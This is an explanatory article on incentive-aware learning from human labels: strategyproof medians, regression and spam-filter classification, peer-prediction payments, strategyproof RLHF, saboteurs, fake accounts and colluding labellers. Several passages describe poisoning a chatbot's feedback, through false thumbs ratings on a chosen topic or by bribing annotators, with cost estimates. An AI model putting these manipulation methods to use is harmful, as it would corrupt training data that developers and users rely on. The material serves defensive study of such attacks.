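Other users are unlikely to notice a false rating. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, points out that the interface collects ratings from individuals and discourages users from discussing them together. On Community Notes, by contrast, anyone can examine the published ratings. Of the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they used them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. A provider with many such users has plenty of honest ratings overall but may have very few on the subject an attacker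 picks.

Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack. The researchers trained only models with public weights, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

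## Labellers with a stake in the result

People who rate a chatbot or train a company's spam filter often care how the finished system will treat them. Strategic labellers give false labels only when doing so would get them a result they prefer, so an operator may be able to choose a method that gives them no reason to lie.

Suppose a site publishes one score for a restaurant, and three reviewers think it deserves 4, 5 and 9. Each wants the published score to be as close as possible to their own. If the site publishes the average, honest reports give 6, but the third reviewer can raise it to 9 by reporting 18. If the site publishes the median, the middle report, the result is 5 whether the third reviewer reports 9 or 18. The third reviewer can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from 9. The first reviewer can only raise it, which takes it further from 4,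 and the second already has the score they want.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof for people who want a number close to their own, and the average isn't. Whether the median is less accurate than the average depends on how the site measures accuracy. The reviewers' distances from the published score add up to 5 under the median and 6 under the average, but the squared distances add up to 17 under the median and 14 under the average.

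### Fitting a function to reported values

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extended this idea to regression, where a program learns a function that outputs a number. Each labeller has an opinion about the correct values for certain inputs and wants the function to come close to them. For example, a search company might pay people to score how well web pages answer a query. For "Jaguar", an animal lover may give the car maker's site an unfairly low score, and a car enthusiast may respond by scoring it too high. Dekel and colleagues also quote a study of the fashion chain Zara, which used shop managers' requests to forecast demand. The study's researchers believed that managers often asked for more stock than they needed, especially when they suspected a shortage.

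If each labeller supplies one value, minimising the sum of absolute errors works like taking the median. Dekel and colleagues proved that this method is group strategyproof, meaning that no group can lie to help one member without hurting another. Minimising squared errors, a very common method, works like taking the average. If two labellers have true values of 2 and 0, and the function must be constant, this method outputs 1. If the first labeller reports 4 instead, the output becomes 2, which is the value that labeller wants.

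A labeller who supplies several values can sometimes gain by lying, even when the method minimises absolute error. Dekel and colleagues' remedy, project-and-fit, finds the function that best fits each labeller's values and replaces those values with the function's outputs. It then fits one function to all the replacements. For constant functions, this method is group strategyproof, and its total error is at most three times the minimum. No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple.

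Project-and-fit can fail when the function is a straight line. Suppose one labeller's true points are (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another's are (1, 1) and (2, 0). The program fits the line $y=x/4$, which has an average error of 0.625 at the second labeller's points. If that labeller reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the best fit becomes a flat line at 1, and the labeller's average error against the true labels falls to 0.5.

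### Choosing a spam filter

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies labels with two possible values. In its example, a company asks its managers to label the last 1,000 all-staff messages as work or spam. The head of research thinks that roughly 90% of the messages from Sales are useless, but labels every message from Sales as spam. The head of Sales labels them all as work.

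In the simplest case, the company must either block all the messages or deliver them all. Suppose one manager has three messages and considers two spam, while another has two and considers both fine. If both label honestly, "fine" wins by three labels to two, so the first manager disagrees with the result on two of their three messages. That manager can get all the messages blocked by labelling all three as spam, and would then disagree with the result on only one.

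Meir and colleagues prevent this by counting all of a manager's messages as whichever label that manager gives most often. The first manager then contributes three votes for "spam" with or without the lie. A manager who mostly sees spam already casts every vote for "spam", and a lie could only shift those votes to "fine", so no manager can gain by lying, even as part of a group.

This rule reduces accuracy. In the example, it blocks the messages, which contradicts three of the five true labels, while delivering them would contradict only two. In general, if the rule chooses "spam", managers who mostly see spam hold at least half of all the messages, and each of them considers at least half of their own messages to be spam. At least a quarter of all the true labels are therefore "spam", so at most three quarters contradict the result. Choosing "not spam" would contradict at least a quarter,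 so the rule makes at most three times as many errors as necessary.

No strategyproof method can guarantee much less than this without using chance. The proof compares three cases, here with 101 messages per manager.

| Case | First manager's labels | Second manager's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 101 spam | 50 spam, 51 fine |
| B | 101 spam | 101 fine |
| C | 51 spam, 50 fine | 101 fine |

The second manager prefers "fine" in both A and B. If a method chose "fine" in only one of them, the second manager could always get it by reporting the labels from that case. A strategyproof method must therefore give the same answer in A and B. The first manager prefers "spam" in both B and C, so by the same argument the method must give the same answer in all three cases. If that answer is "spam", it contradicts 151 labels in case C, where "fine" would contradict 51. If it is "fine", the counts are the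 same in case A, with "spam" and "fine" swapped. In one case or the other, the method makes almost three times as many errors as necessary, and the ratio approaches three as the number of messages grows.

Randomizing the choice between the two options reduces the factor to two. For more complicated filters, the company can pick a manager at random and use the filter that best fits that manager's labels. The chosen manager has no reason to lie, and the others have no influence. If all the managers labelled the same messages, this also limits the errors. Suppose the best overall filter disagrees with each manager on 1% of messages. The chosen filter disagrees with the chosen manager on at most 1%, because it fits that manager's labels at least as well as the best overall filter does. The chosen manager and any other manager each disagree with the best overall filter on 1%, so they disagree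 with each other on at most 2%. The chosen filter therefore disagrees with any other manager on at most 3%.

With $n$ equally important managers, the expected error is at most $3-2/n$ times the minimum. Meir and colleagues cite a proof that no strategyproof method can guarantee a lower factor for every set of filters. Without randomness, the factor can grow in proportion to $n$.

The guarantee weakens when managers label only a random sample. A manager who considers most mail spam might happen to receive only good messages, and would then gain by labelling them spam. Meir and colleagues therefore assume that people don't lie for a very small gain, and prove nearly the same limit if the sample is large enough.

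In all these results, an error occurs when the filter disagrees with what a manager sincerely thinks. The model has no independently correct answer, so a guarantee of few errors doesn't mean the filter is right.

### Paying people to agree

Payments can remove the need to give up accuracy. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays the loss the result causes everyone else. Suppose the restaurant site publishes the average and measures each reviewer's loss by the squared distance. If the third reviewer reports honestly, they lose 9 and pay 5 for the others' losses, for a total of 14. Reporting 18 would reduce their own loss to zero but raise their payment, and therefore their total, to 41. Dekel and colleagues point out that this works for any measure of loss, but groups can manipulate it and charging internet users is often impractical.

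Paid annotators may not care about the finished system and may just want to earn their fee without reading the messages. An operator can catch some of them with questions whose answers it knows, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels typically have no true answer, because annotators can legitimately disagree. Peer prediction instead pays annotators according to how their reports relate to those of other annotators.

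The simplest version is output agreement, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes as scoring a person by how often they agree with another. Suppose half of all messages are spam, careful workers are independently right 80% of the time, and the operator pays each of two workers 10 cents whenever they give a message the same label. Two honest workers agree on 68% of messages, so each earns an average of 6.8 cents per message. If the other worker is honest, a worker who reports the opposite of what they think averages only 3.2 cents, so honesty pays best.

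However, if both workers answer "fine" every time without reading anything, they always agree and earn 10 cents. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because neither worker can earn more by being the only one to change their answers, and the answers contain no information about the messages. Output agreement also discourages reports of rare problems. If 10% of messages are spam, a worker who thinks a message is spam should expect an honest colleague to agree only 38% of the time, so the worker would earn more on average by answering "fine".

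Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed both problems in 2013 by using several messages at once. Their method rewards two workers when their answers to a message agree and penalizes them when their answers to two different messages agree. The table shows the average pay per message when half of them are spam.

| What both workers do | Agree on the same message | Agree on different messages | Pay for agreement | Pay after the penalty |
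|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 6.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Always answer "fine" | 100% | 100% | 10 cents | 0 |
| Guess independently | 50% | 50% | 5 cents | 0 |

The penalty removes the reward for always giving the same answer, and the operator can raise the rate until 1.8 cents becomes a reasonable wage. The penalty also makes it worthwhile to report spam when spam is rare. If 10% of messages are spam, colleagues answer "spam" to 26% of all messages but to 38% of those a worker thinks are spam, so reporting "spam" brings that worker more reward than penalty. Two workers who both reversed every label would still earn as much as honest ones.

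*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the approach to more than two possible answers. Under its mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and honest reporting pays strictly more than any strategy that avoids the work. The mechanism can estimate from the reports which answers tend to go together, though its guarantee is then slightly weaker.

*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) credits Kong and Schoenebeck with another version, which pays each worker the mutual information between their reports and a colleague's, a measure of how much one set of answers helps predict the other. This is about 0.1 bits per message for the two honest workers and zero for a worker who always says "fine". Distorting answers can't add information about what a colleague saw, so honesty gives the highest expected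 payment whatever the colleague does.

All these schemes depend on paying the labellers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that work on incentives for chatbot training typically assumes contracted, professional annotators. A member of the public who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is not paid, so the company has no fee to reduce.

### Strategyproof training from preferences

Labellers who care about a chatbot's answers can distort the reward model by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two qualities of an answer, say detail and clarity. Answer style A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on clarity. The first labeller values only detail and the second only clarity, so their combined reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, and the chatbot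 learns A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike clarity as much as they like detail, A's combined reward falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, and the chatbot learns B. The first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

They proved that a single strategic labeller can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can also produce a chatbot that is $k$ times worse for them overall than the best one, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election among possible answers and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. The theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed answers, and either approach can be terrible for nearly everyone.

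For example, suppose each of 100 labellers has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Choosing one labeller's favourite gives a total value of 1, while the compromise gives 99. The factor of three for spam filters doesn't apply here. It holds because managers who all nearly agree with one filter must also nearly agree with one another, but people who all like the same compromise may have completely different favourites.

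Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding an assumption. Roughly, the developer must be able to adjust each feature of the chatbot's answers independently, such as making them more detailed without making them less clear. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, a lie gains at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If everyone is honest, the chatbot falls short of the best one by at most about

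$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

Both expressions leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on which comparisons the labellers saw. With 16 features and 1,600 comparisons per labeller, the limit on the gain from lying is 0.1. With 100 such labellers, however, the second term of the shortfall is 10, and reducing it to 0.4, the size of the first term, would take a million comparisons per labeller. The theorem therefore guarantees little about accuracy for datasets of ordinary size.

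Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proposed letting people vote on the answer to each query the chatbot will face. The vote counts only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating doesn't help. Voting for an answer never makes that answer less likely, so people also gain nothing by voting against their own preference. One such method answers each query as a randomly chosen person would, and the developer can train a single model to have the same average effect.

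Ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly harm a minority. If an answer benefits 99 people by 1 unit each and harms one person by 1,000, the random method still gives that answer 99% of the time. The loss has no limit in the worst case, which is consistent with the impossibility result. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real preferences on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

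In the same model, ordinary training from human feedback is also strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer. But under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, people with a slight preference choose inconsistently, so someone who would honestly pick answer A 60% of the time can exaggerate by picking it every time. If that person is one of ten equally weighted labellers, A's share of the labels rises by 4 percentage points.

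A similar conflict arises when people's rankings are combined. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of an impossibility result for four or more alternatives. It also proves that strategyproofness is incompatible with majority consistency, which concerns respecting the majority's preferences between pairs of alternatives.

### Saboteurs

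A self-interested labeller wants a system that works well by their own standards, while a saboteur wants it to make mistakes or works for somebody who does. A strategyproof method gives labellers a reason to report what they really want, which helps the operator only if the labellers want the correct result. A spammer who wants a message delivered will label it "fine", and no strategyproof method gives the spammer a reason to label it differently.

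Dekel and colleagues aim to discourage false labels rather than tolerate them. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) makes the same distinction and notes that the right incentives could produce uncorrupted data if the assumptions about people's motives hold. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argues that strategic and malicious manipulation have nearly the same mathematics. The argument concerns people who alter the inputs to a classifier, such as college applicants who pay for test preparation. Unlike a defence that withstands the changes whatever the motive, one that removes the incentive to make them works only on people who have that incentive.

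Payments stop encouraging honest labels once somebody offers workers more to lie. In the output agreement example, a false label costs a worker 3.6 cents in expected pay. In the earlier chatbot example, 31 flipped labels reversed the chatbot's preference on one topic, so a briber would need only about $1.12 to cover the workers' losses.

Some strategyproof methods, such as taking the median, still limit the damage. If one saboteur joins 100 honest reviewers, the median stays between the 50th and 51st honest scores, whatever the saboteur reports. Picking one labeller at random is also strategyproof, but it doesn't protect against sabotage, because the saboteur has about a 1% chance of being picked and deciding the whole result. Trusted sets, limits on influence and certificates still work, because they don't depend on a labeller's motives.

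### One person with many accounts

Strategyproofness normally assumes one report per person. The reviewer who thinks the restaurant deserves 9 could open two more accounts and report 9 from each. The reports would then be 4, 5, 9, 9 and 9, with a median of 9, and all three of the reviewer's reports would be honest. Extra accounts also help when the operator picks a labeller at random, since someone who adds 100 accounts to a pool of 100 people gets at least an even chance of deciding the result.

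Payment schemes can also reward people for opening extra accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tested ways of dividing credit among people who supply training data. One method was the Shapley value, which gives each account its average contribution over all the orders in which the accounts could join. Under this method, a contributor who split into three accounts received 1.6 times as much credit as before. When every account received an equal share, the contributor received 2.4 times as much.

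When the operator knew who owned the three accounts, treating them as one removed the gain. Grouping accounts with nearly identical data worked when the accounts submitted copies, but when they didn't, the contributor still received 1.61 times as much. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains why comparing reports can't always show whether they came from the same person. Two people may independently observe the same thing and report it identically, and one person can report a single observation in two very different ways.

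*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a related experiment in which ten real hospitals trained a shared model by sending updates to it, while fake hospitals sent noise. With 15 fake hospitals, a defence based on the median size of the updates failed, and the model's AUROC fell to 0.435, which is worse than guessing. A defence that ignored suspiciously similar updates kept it at 0.888, almost the same as without an attack. But when five fake hospitals each added different noise, their updates were less alike than those from the real hospitals, and the defence eventually gave the fake hospitals all the weight.

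Against extra accounts, the operator therefore still needs identity checks, expensive accounts, earned influence or a trusted set.

### Groups that coordinate

Group strategyproofness rules out lies that help some members of a group without hurting others, but it doesn't cover bribes. If the reviewer who thinks the score should be 9 pays the one who thinks it should be 5 to report 9, the median becomes 9. The second reviewer dislikes the new score but may consider the money enough to make up for it.

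A group can also defeat the penalty that Dasgupta and Ghosh added to peer prediction. Suppose two workers label each message by a shared coin toss, like the pair who defeated Dawid and Skene's method. Their labels always match on the same message but match only half the time on different messages, so each worker earns 5 cents instead of the 1.8 cents they would earn by labelling honestly. Workers who paste every message into the same language model could benefit in the same way.

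Pairing workers at random helps against small groups. A coin tosser paired with an honest worker earns nothing on average, so a group earns more by sharing a coin than by working honestly only if the group makes up more than 36% of the workforce. This deters people who want to earn more, but a group that wants a particular false label may accept lower pay.

Assigning messages at random also makes that harder. If ten colluders work among 1,000 people and five people label each message, the chance that three or more colluders receive the message they care about is about 1 in 140,000.
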